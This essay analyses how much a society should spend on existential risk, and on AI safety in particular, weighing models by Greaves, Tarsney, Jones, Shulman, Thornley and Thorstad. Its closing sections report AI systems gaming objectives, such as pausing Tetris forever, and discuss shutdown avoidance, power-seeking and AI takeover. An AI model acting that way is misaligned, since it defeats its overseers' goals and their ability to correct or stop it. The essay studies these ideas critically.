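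On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population figure, AI work does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. If nets stand in for helping the poorest, R is 4,000 and the best share is exactly half of world output. But the first $1 billion removes only a hundredth of their 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If spending continues along the logarithmic curve to half of world output, the chance falls to about 0.087%. A society that followed the formula would give up half its consumption to remove about an eighth of a one-in-a-thousand risk. That may be right if 100 trillion lives depend on it. But it is a good deal less appealing than the general claim that society should spend more on AI safety, and few people persuaded by that claim have accepted giving up half of consumption.

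### How far the answer moves

An R of 4,000 means little without the level of spending at which it was estimated. If the AI figure holds at today's spending of about $1 billion a year, the best share is 50%. If it held only at the $30 million or less spent annually when Greaves and MacAskill wrote, returns have already fallen more than thirtyfold, and the best share is about 2.5%.

The same point explains why, oddly, higher current spending raises the recommended share in the formula. Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants alone come to about 0.001% of world output in 2026, and the true total might be ten times that. If R is still the same at the higher total, the cause has absorbed ten times as much money without its advantage shrinking, so it must have more room for funding than previously thought, and the 4,000 in the formula becomes 400. If R was estimated before the extra money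 arrived, it has since fallen by a factor of ten and the recommended share is unchanged.

The shape of the curve matters even more. The next table keeps Greaves and Tarsney's other assumptions. In the third column of shares, marginal value falls to a quarter, rather than a half, with each doubling. The last column uses the square-root returns that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields.

| R | Logarithmic, now spending 0.001% | Logarithmic, now spending 0.01% | Faster: each doubling quarters marginal value | Slower: square-root returns |
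|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 0.016% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 20% | 0.05% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 0.16% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 96% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

The society would spend half a per cent of its output on existential risk under the faster curve, even with the highest estimate of R. Under the slower curve, someone who thinks this work is only ten times as good as giving cash to the poorest should want to spend nearly a third of output on it.

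Neither extreme is very believable over the whole range of spending. Cotton-Barratt expects returns late in a field's life to fall faster than logarithmically. A more sensible guess might be square-root returns for the first hundredfold increase in spending and logarithmic returns after that, which gives exactly the shares in the column for current spending of 0.01%. But any recommendation to spend 71% of world output relies on extrapolating a rule of thumb through sixteen doublings of spending, from a field that employs few people to one that employs most people. The 0.25% recommendation needs only eight. The larger the recommended share, the further the curve has been extrapolated and the less reason there is to trust it.

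### From world output to the altruistic budget

Greaves and Tarsney's society has already abolished poverty by sharing its consumption equally. Money for reducing existential risk therefore comes out of the ordinary spending of people who live on more than $12,000 a year. An extra dollar does one twenty-fifth as much good for them as for someone living on $500, which is why R = 10 justifies a 250-fold increase.

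A real altruistic budget has a stronger alternative use, which is giving to the many people who still live on $500 a year. Suppose a dollar given to them always did one unit of good, while an extra dollar spent on reducing risk currently did R units. A society should then increase its risk spending only until an extra dollar there also did one unit. With logarithmic returns, that happens when risk spending reaches R times its current level.

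For R = 10, that means about $12 billion a year, or 1.5% of the $791 billion of American charity and foreign aid. For R = 100, it means about $118 billion, or 15%. The whole budget should go to existential risk only when R passes about 670. The 15% is probably too low, since returns to cash would also fall as the poorest became less poor. But cash may not be the best near-term use of the money. If malaria nets did eight times as much good per dollar as cash, the threshold for spending the whole budget on existential risk would rise from 670 to more than 5,000.

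A donor with a few thousand dollars can ignore diminishing returns, since her gift is too small to move along any of these curves. Large donors as a group may soon move along them quickly. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five more Gates Foundations. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Nobody expects all of the money to go to existential risk. If it did, someone who puts R at 10 would have to conclude that the field had more than three times as much money as it should, while someone who puts R at 1,000 would still want more.

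### What falling returns look like in practice

GiveWell is a rare example of a funder whose marginal returns can be seen falling as it spends more. It measures grants by how much good they do per dollar, as a multiple of a fixed benchmark, and sets its threshold at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it. In 2026, expecting more money, it cut the threshold from 8 times the benchmark to 6. It estimates that this may lead to about $90 million of grants this year that it would not otherwise have made. Most of its programmes are still well above the threshold, so the good done by the average dollar has fallen much less than the good done by the marginal dollar.

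A fall from 8 to 6 is a loss of a quarter. GiveWell's grants may grow from $418 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, and if returns were strictly logarithmic, that growth would have cut marginal value by more than half, to a little over 3. The comparison is rough, because GiveWell bases its threshold on forecasts of money and opportunities over time, not on a measured curve. Two things could help its returns hold up. It spent part of the extra money on finding better programmes. Its research team grew from 38 people to 79 over two years, and the new staff have been looking in areas that GiveWell used to ignore, such as medical oxygen. Cuts in foreign aid also left good programmes without money, which raised the returns available at every level of spending.

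Funders of AI safety could benefit in the same way if they pay people to find and start new projects. But GiveWell can count malaria deaths, so it has some idea of what it gives up when it lowers its threshold. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether the marginal AI safety grant does 10 or 10,000 times as much good as cash, so a society that spent too much on AI safety might not notice.

### Two pictures of a longtermist society

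If the best share did turn out to be very large, what would life be like? Greaves and Tarsney sketch two possibilities.

In the austere society, most people work in narrowly targeted jobs that do little for anyone alive. The biggest employers are asteroid defence, mathematical laboratories working on AI safety, and counterterrorism operations against biological weapons. A few people grow enough rice and beans to keep the laboratories running, and a few teach the next generation to continue the work. There is little healthcare, because leaving illness untreated is generally more cost-effective. There are no arts or games.

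In the other scenario, returns to targeted work fall quickly, so it takes up only a small part of the economy. After that, the best remaining ways to protect the future are things people already want: competent government, a working economy, and a free, educated and happy population that produces good ideas and doesn't turn to violent extremism. Such a society looks much like a well-run society that cares only about the present.

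Greaves and Tarsney find the austere picture "somewhat less plausible", mainly for psychological reasons. They argue that even a society that unanimously accepted longtermism would soon face burnout, backlash and conflict if it asked this much of people, so the austere arrangement would not last. That is a good reason to expect less austerity, but it doesn't show how fast returns fall. If R is 10,000 and the logarithmic curve holds, the formula, which doesn't account for burnout, still implies a world nearer the austere one. The two-way split between consumption and risk also leaves out the likelihood that people who live on rice and beans without healthcare do worse research.

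If good schools and competent government count as spending on existential risk, a society could report that half its output went to the far future without changing very much, so the percentage would be a poor measure of its priorities. Critics who fear longtermism and supporters who find it harmless may sometimes be picturing different societies that spend the same share of output on the far future.

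Someone appalled by the austere society might also accept that it would be best but deny that anyone has to build it. Greaves and Tarsney compare this with global poverty. Most conscientious people reject the idea that they must give away 99% of their income, but they don't conclude that they have no obligation to help the poor. Similarly, if the austere society would be best, it is much more plausible that people ought to move significantly towards it than that they ought not to move at all.

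### Several catastrophes at once

So far existential risk has been a single item in the budget, but it includes pandemics, nuclear war, AI and more, each with its own advocates and cost-benefit case. Adding up the spending that each case justifies on its own gives too high a total. Suppose Greaves and Tarsney's society faced two separate risks, each receiving 0.001% of output and with an R of 10,000. Considered alone, each would justify spending 71% of world output, for an impossible total of 143%. Applying the formula to both at once gives each about 42%.

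Martin and Pindyck (2015) studied this problem in general in *Averting Catastrophes*. They measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by the largest share of consumption that a society would permanently give up to prevent it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless the society acts, and each would halve consumption. The society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert either one, and averting each costs 35%, so an ordinary cost-benefit test applied to each project separately approves both.

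But the society should avert only one catastrophe. Paying 35% for the first leaves it poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. It would give up 60% to avert both, not 80%, so after the first, averting the second is worth only a third of what remains, less than the 35% it costs. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, where higher is better, doing nothing scores −5, averting both −4.73 and averting one −4.62.

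Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then reconsidering can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes, where averting the first is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, and averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If the society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better, but the best plan is to avert only the two smaller ones. The only reliable method is to compare every possible combination.

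How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm from losing consumption grows as people get poorer. With logarithmic returns to consumption, which Greaves and Tarsney assume, Martin and Pindyck's simple test works because they express each cost as a percentage of remaining consumption. The test fails at the steeper rates common in economics. Martin and Pindyck also consider a society that can lower the probability of a catastrophe instead of eliminating it. If each further cut costs the same proportion of consumption, the society should fully avert some catastrophes, ignore others and partly avert at most one. Spreading resources across all of them becomes best only when returns diminish, so that later cuts in each risk cost more than early ones.

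Martin and Pindyck's rough figures cover a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of these on its own is worth more than it costs. With a moderate dislike of loss, society should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes, which would take about 11% of consumption every year. With a stronger dislike, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the inputs speculative and largely illustrative, and none of the seven is extinction. The change over climate is still a problem for anyone who wants to rank causes once and fund them from the top, because the right set changed even though the probabilities and the costs of prevention stayed the same.

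## How much is already justified by the interests of people alive now?

The large spending shares in Greaves and Tarsney's formula depend mostly on people who may live in the future. But a catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill everyone alive at the time, and governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on protecting their citizens' lives. If that method supports heavy spending against catastrophes, a society could do much of what longtermists want without accepting longtermism.

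### What a government will pay to prevent a death

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the same hazard this year, and each would pay $1,420 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks and isn't meant as the price of a particular person's life.

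Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate how much people value reducing their risk of death. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe what people do, such as buying smoke alarms or demanding higher wages for servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. They also discount later benefits by up to 7% a year. At 7%, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved now.

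The studies usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, so applying the result to a 1% chance that everybody dies is a large extrapolation.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid. Facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount for Covid.

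In his second argument, he values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the risk.

The full model drops that condition. In it, a typical 40-year-old American divides her income between consumption and AI safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. The chance of that is 1% with no safety spending. Spending can cut this risk by at most half, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The model gives no weight to future generations.

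Her life is worth $10 million now and $7.5 million in ten years' time, when she has fewer years left. After a small discount, that is about 120 years of consumption. Removing all the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's consumption, which Jones calls her willingness to pay (WTP). She should spend nothing on safety if

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove and T is the number of years of spending. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so she spends, and Jones calculates that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the initial risk were 0.1%, or if money could remove only a tenth of it, the best amount would be zero.

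Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%.

| Simulation | Average best share of GDP | Cases where the best share is zero | Cases where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value on future generations | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same, but initial risk from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |
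| Some value on one future generation, as large as today's population | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |

The best policy in this model is nearly always to spend either nothing or a great deal. Fewer than 2% of the cases in the first row fall between zero and 1% of GDP.

These shares seem inconsistent with the inputs. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs the 40-year-old almost 1.6 years of consumption, but removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year to her. Jones appears to count ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. Counting the cost for all ten years removes T from the test, which becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 (about 0.4 without the formula's approximation). The first dollar then buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so she should spend nothing. In the first simulation, the proportion of cases with zero spending rises from a third to more than four-fifths.

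Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher. With Jones's other main inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the chance of extinction within the decade exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the best level of spending is around 8% of GDP a year.

In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios. By March he had softened this to "can be justified", and he kept that wording in the published chapter's abstract.

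Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds the call for significant investment "incontrovertible" but doubts that the value of a statistical life predicts what societies will pay to avoid extinction. She tests this with asteroid defence, roughly estimating that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of an asteroid devastating the country over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the end of his ten-year period. Public opposition is low, with only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey saying NASA should not do this work.

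Chevalier suggests that spending is low because people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because they may be poor at judging small probabilities. She also points out that a country pays the full cost of making AI safer but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised another difficulty in his discussion slides on Jones's paper. Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it, so a society may not be able to buy safety separately. His comparison with climate change is more favorable to Jones's argument. The United States already spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing and limiting climate damage, so spending 1% on a serious risk would have precedent.

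### A package that passes an ordinary test

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of specific measures against global catastrophe would pass the test that American agencies apply to road safety, rather than what share of GDP would be best to spend. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. An average American's chance of dying in such an event within ten years is then about 1%, ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

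| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biosecurity work in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176 billion |
| A network that monitors water and sewage for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Arms control and other steps against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

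The package would cost about $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. At the department's current value of $14.2 million a life, the discounted benefit is more than three times the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

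The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this by asking readers to picture many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They acknowledge that this is a judgement. Their best guess is 0.5 points, and on their cautious inputs the package would still pay for itself at 0.06.

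Shulman and Thornley's argument for pandemic spending doesn't depend on such a guess. The measures they propose cost about $30 billion a year. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad occur about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent only a fifth of them. Nearly 94% of the itemised package would therefore go to a cause that people can support without a theory of the far future, or even of extinction.

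### What citizens would accept

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for this kind of policy. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk. A government acting on that premise might raise consumption taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Citizens would vote such a government out. Shulman and Thornley think there are clear moral objections to imposing such a policy, and that attempts to get it adopted would fail anyway.

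Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so policies based on it rarely cost them much more than they would choose to pay. It is also familiar, because presidents since Reagan have required agencies to use it for major regulations. But the practice is less secure than Shulman and Thornley suggest. Feldscher reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (2026) that the Environmental Protection Agency moved in January 2026 to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. The government may therefore be slow to start counting the benefits of safer AI.

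A longtermist can reply that people who don't yet exist have no vote. Tyler John observes in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* that modern states do very little for future generations, although some writers argue that states owe them more than they owe present citizens. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) consider in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* whether democratic principles support this complaint. One principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and another gives a say to everyone a government rules. Both seem at first to include future people, so an electorate that leaves most of them out looks unrepresentative.

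Schmidt and Barrett respond that today's choices change which people will be born, so it is unclear whom a choice makes worse off. They add that a present government may not rule future people, who can repeal its laws.

The second answer works for a pension law but fails for a permanent dictatorship, which nobody could repeal. Extinction can't be reversed either, but if it happens there will be no future people whose interests the government failed to represent. Schmidt and Barrett raise a similar puzzle about justice, asking who has been treated unjustly if nobody comes to exist. The appeal to unrepresented voters is therefore strongest for people who will exist in any case, and weakest for extinction prevention, which receives most longtermist funding.

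Even if future people deserve a voice, somebody alive has to speak for them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that this leads to expert panels with vetoes over elected officials and spending rules that voters can't undo. Schmidt and Barrett don't think longtermism and democracy must conflict, but they too warn longtermists against a permanent state of emergency, which could entrench bad values or a dictator.

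Shulman and Thornley suggest persuading people instead of overriding them. Governments can include in their calculations what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. Some evidence suggests people can be persuaded. In one survey, the share who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

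Shulman and Thornley are least convincing when they claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would cut existential risk by "almost as much" as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that the best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and that each measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. Monitoring that halves the second then removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

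But even a small cut in risk can matter enormously to a longtermist. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population figure, a further cut of 1 in 10,000 is worth 10 billion lives. A policy that omitted that cut would be close to the longtermist's choice in percentage points but far from it in expected value. A longtermist can still accept that policy by accepting a limit on what a state may demand of its citizens, which is compatible with counting future people equally.

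### How speculative is AI risk?

By 2026 the answer differs for each step of the argument. Researchers have observed that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their designers didn't intend. Shulman and Thornley list a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that was trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and kept running right when researchers moved the coin. These are toy cases, but developers now let AI agents act on real computer systems, where similar faults can do damage. Engineers can find and count such faults, so this step is no longer speculative.

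The probability of extinction is still a matter of judgement. Ord's figure of 10% over a century is about 1% a decade if the risk is spread evenly, which is below the 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected version of Jones's model. Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those answers were not specifically about the next ten years. Lashkari gives reasons to distrust them, including how the questions were framed. Someone who expects very powerful AI systems within a few years should assign more of the century's risk to this decade, and could exceed 2.4% while accepting Ord's figure for the century.

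We know least about how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones assumes that a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove a quarter of it, while Greaves and MacAskill assume that the first $1 billion would remove 1%. No experiment can yet show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Where the disagreement still matters

If the interests of people alive now justified spending 1% of American GDP on AI safety, that would be about $290 billion a year, roughly 250 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI and biosecurity in 2026. Few longtermists have a plan for using that much, and the dispute over how to divide philanthropic money would matter little by comparison. But the 1% figure depends on a high risk or very effective spending, and with a lower estimate much of the dispute would remain.

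If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, rather than Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1%, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, then on their assumption about the first $1 billion, that money saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Spending has grown more than thirtyfold since they made the estimate, so on the logarithmic curve saving a life now costs about $37,500, roughly nine times the $4,000 it costs with malaria nets. Only about one in 24 of those saved would be American, so the cost for each American life is around $900,000, far below $14.2 million.

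On these figures, the American government should spend more on AI safety for its own citizens' sake, up to perhaps sixteen times today's roughly $1 billion, which is still only about 0.05% of GDP. Beyond that, an extra dollar would no longer pay for itself. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive should buy malaria nets if they give no weight to future generations, and fund AI safety if they do. The disagreement over longtermism therefore affects where the donor should give, but not whether the government should spend more.

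Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package gives a similar result. If it cuts the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the chance by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. Either figure is excellent value for a government but poor value compared with bed nets. A cost-benefit case for public spending on preventing catastrophes doesn't show that charities should move money from global health to the same measures.

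Covid alone is enough to justify a large public programme against pandemics, so the argument about concentration has little practical importance there. For nuclear war, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour more spending than longtermism does. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% but the existential risk from one at about 0.1%, so most of the benefit of preventing it goes to people who would otherwise die in it.

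Refuges, at the other extreme, would save at most a small fraction of the people alive today, so almost all their value lies in the descendants the survivors could have. AI safety falls in between. The interests of people alive today support spending more public money on it, but they are not enough to show that it should receive most of a society's giving.

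## How far can the estimates be trusted?

The case for giving AI safety most of a society's money therefore depends on lives that are centuries away, but Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Even over shorter periods, accuracy falls as forecasters look further into the future. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political predictions got closer to chance over five years, though they were still somewhat better than guessing. Because the future is so large, even a little influence over it might outweigh everything else. Tarsney tries to work out how quickly that influence would have to fade for other considerations to matter more.

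### When later events erase the difference

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. After that, the research can stop making a difference. A catastrophe could destroy the civilisation it had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place.

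If events that would end a benefit happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). This works like a discount rate, but it comes from the chance that the benefit has disappeared, not from caring less about later people. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, 37% of the expected benefit is left after 10,000 years and almost none after 100,000.

Tarsney deliberately uses a low estimate of how much $1 million can achieve. He supposes that if everybody worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by one percentage point. He then credits $1 million with its proportional share of that increase, about 1 in 50 trillion. He considers two futures. In one, humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth about what it is now. In the other, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light,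 with 300 million people around the average star, so the number of inhabited stars grows with the cube of time.

| Rate of cancelling events | Rough chance of one in a century | Research compared with public health, if humanity stays on Earth | The same, if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 10% | 0.00001 times as good | 0.0003 times |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% | 0.0001 times | 3.3 times |
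| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.1% | 0.001 times | 33,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million a year | 0.01% | 0.01 times | 47 million times |

If humanity settles space, the research does more expected good than the alternative as long as events that would cancel its effects have less than about a 1.3% chance of happening each century. If humanity stays on Earth, those events would have to happen less than once in 80 million years.

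The Earth column looks hopeless mainly because 1 in 50 trillion is so small. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate implies 1 in 100 million for the same sum, half a million times as much. If all of that gain lasted until the year 3000, AI work would beat public health even on Earth, provided that cancelling events came less often than about every 170 years. If returns have fallen thirtyfold since they wrote, those events would have to come less often than about every 5,000 years. That seems possible but far from certain.

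Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the average in the space column is about 24 million times the value of public health, although there is an even chance that the research is nearly worthless. Tarsney calculates that the research is still at least 47 times as good as public health even if space settlement has only a 1-in-1,000 chance, and a rate of 1 in a million or lower has only a 1-in-1,000 chance if settlement happens. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround the stars with computers running happy minds raises the multiple above 150 billion. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of such scenarios might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

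He concludes that the case for the far future holds for someone willing to base decisions on minuscule probabilities, though whether to do so is a separate dispute. For anyone else, the case may depend on debatable claims about the world, especially about settling space. He also sees some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because at a rate of 1 in 100,000 nearly all the benefit comes within the next one or two million years.

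### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Many longtermists believe that extinction is quite likely this century and that preventing it is astronomically valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad finds a problem with combining these beliefs. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model, also used by Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

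If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value, a chance of 1 − r of getting the next one, a chance of (1 − r)² of getting the one after, and so on:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

At a risk of 20% a century, survival is worth five centuries. Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

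f r × v / r = f v

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and removing it entirely is worth one century. When the risk is higher, the project removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter by the same proportion.

Even one more century of human life would be very valuable. Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If every later century were as dangerous, and ten billion people lived in each, surviving this one would lead to an expected 60 billion future lives, far fewer than even the smallest population in Greaves and MacAskill's table. If the first $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, as they assume, it would save an expected 60 million lives at $17 each. Allowing for a thirtyfold fall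 in returns, each life would cost about $500, an eighth of the cost with malaria nets. But with logarithmic returns, that advantage would disappear once spending reached about eight times its current level, or a little over 1% of American charity and foreign aid. Pandemic work would cost far more, about $9 million a life, using Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the risk and the cost and the same 60 billion future lives.

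Thorstad then considers a more generous model, in which the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it roughly would if humanity settled space. In this model, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth about 60 times the present century, and a 10% cut in a 0.2% risk is worth 75 million times the present century. The case for prioritizing the far future is therefore stronger when the risk is lower. If the value of a century stays constant and the risk is 20%, even a project that cut the risk by 10% in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

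### A time of perils

The large numbers return if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation's technology may develop faster than its wisdom, and that those which survive this "time of perils" become relatively safe. If the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops to a lower level s, Thorstad's formula for the value of the same project is

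f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) / s

The first part is at most f v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries.

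| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do nearly anything to reduce it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway, and might be better off enjoying the time she has.

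Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population, 100 trillion, equals 10,000 centuries of ten billion lives. Humanity can expect to last that long only if the later risk is about 0.01% a century, so in their table they already assume something like the bottom row. Some longtermists expect far lower risks. One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it absurd that even 0.01% a century leaves practically no chance of surviving ten billion years.

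Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, which would lower the risk. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of the reason to prevent extinction that a united world would have, so unity could make prevention at most twenty times as important to it. But a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000.

The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and pessimists say they don't.

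Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop an AI able to take over the Earth.

He mentions only in a footnote the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. This is the most natural reason for someone who thinks AI is the main danger to expect safety later, because humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. But an authority able to suppress every threat for thousands of years could also be the permanent tyranny that longtermists want to prevent.

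The time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. If existential risk is 20% per century, with a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and a 99% chance that it never falls, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries in expectation. That is 17 times its value in the constant-risk model. Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has established the hypothesis, but relying on the constant-risk estimate requires near certainty that it is false.

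### Would an AI seek power over humanity?

Both calculations depend on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges a leading argument that this chance is high. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence, so capable AI systems whose goals differ from ours would try to take power from us.

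Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to such systems, but the argument also requires that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a simplified mathematical model, the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards is to keep options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so most rewards favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most rewards would favour entering Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or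 counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He thinks training matters much more, because developers don't pick an AI's values at random.

His evidence about real systems is weaker. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that a chatbot can recognise the right answer to a hypothetical question, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do when pursuing a difficult goal unsupervised.

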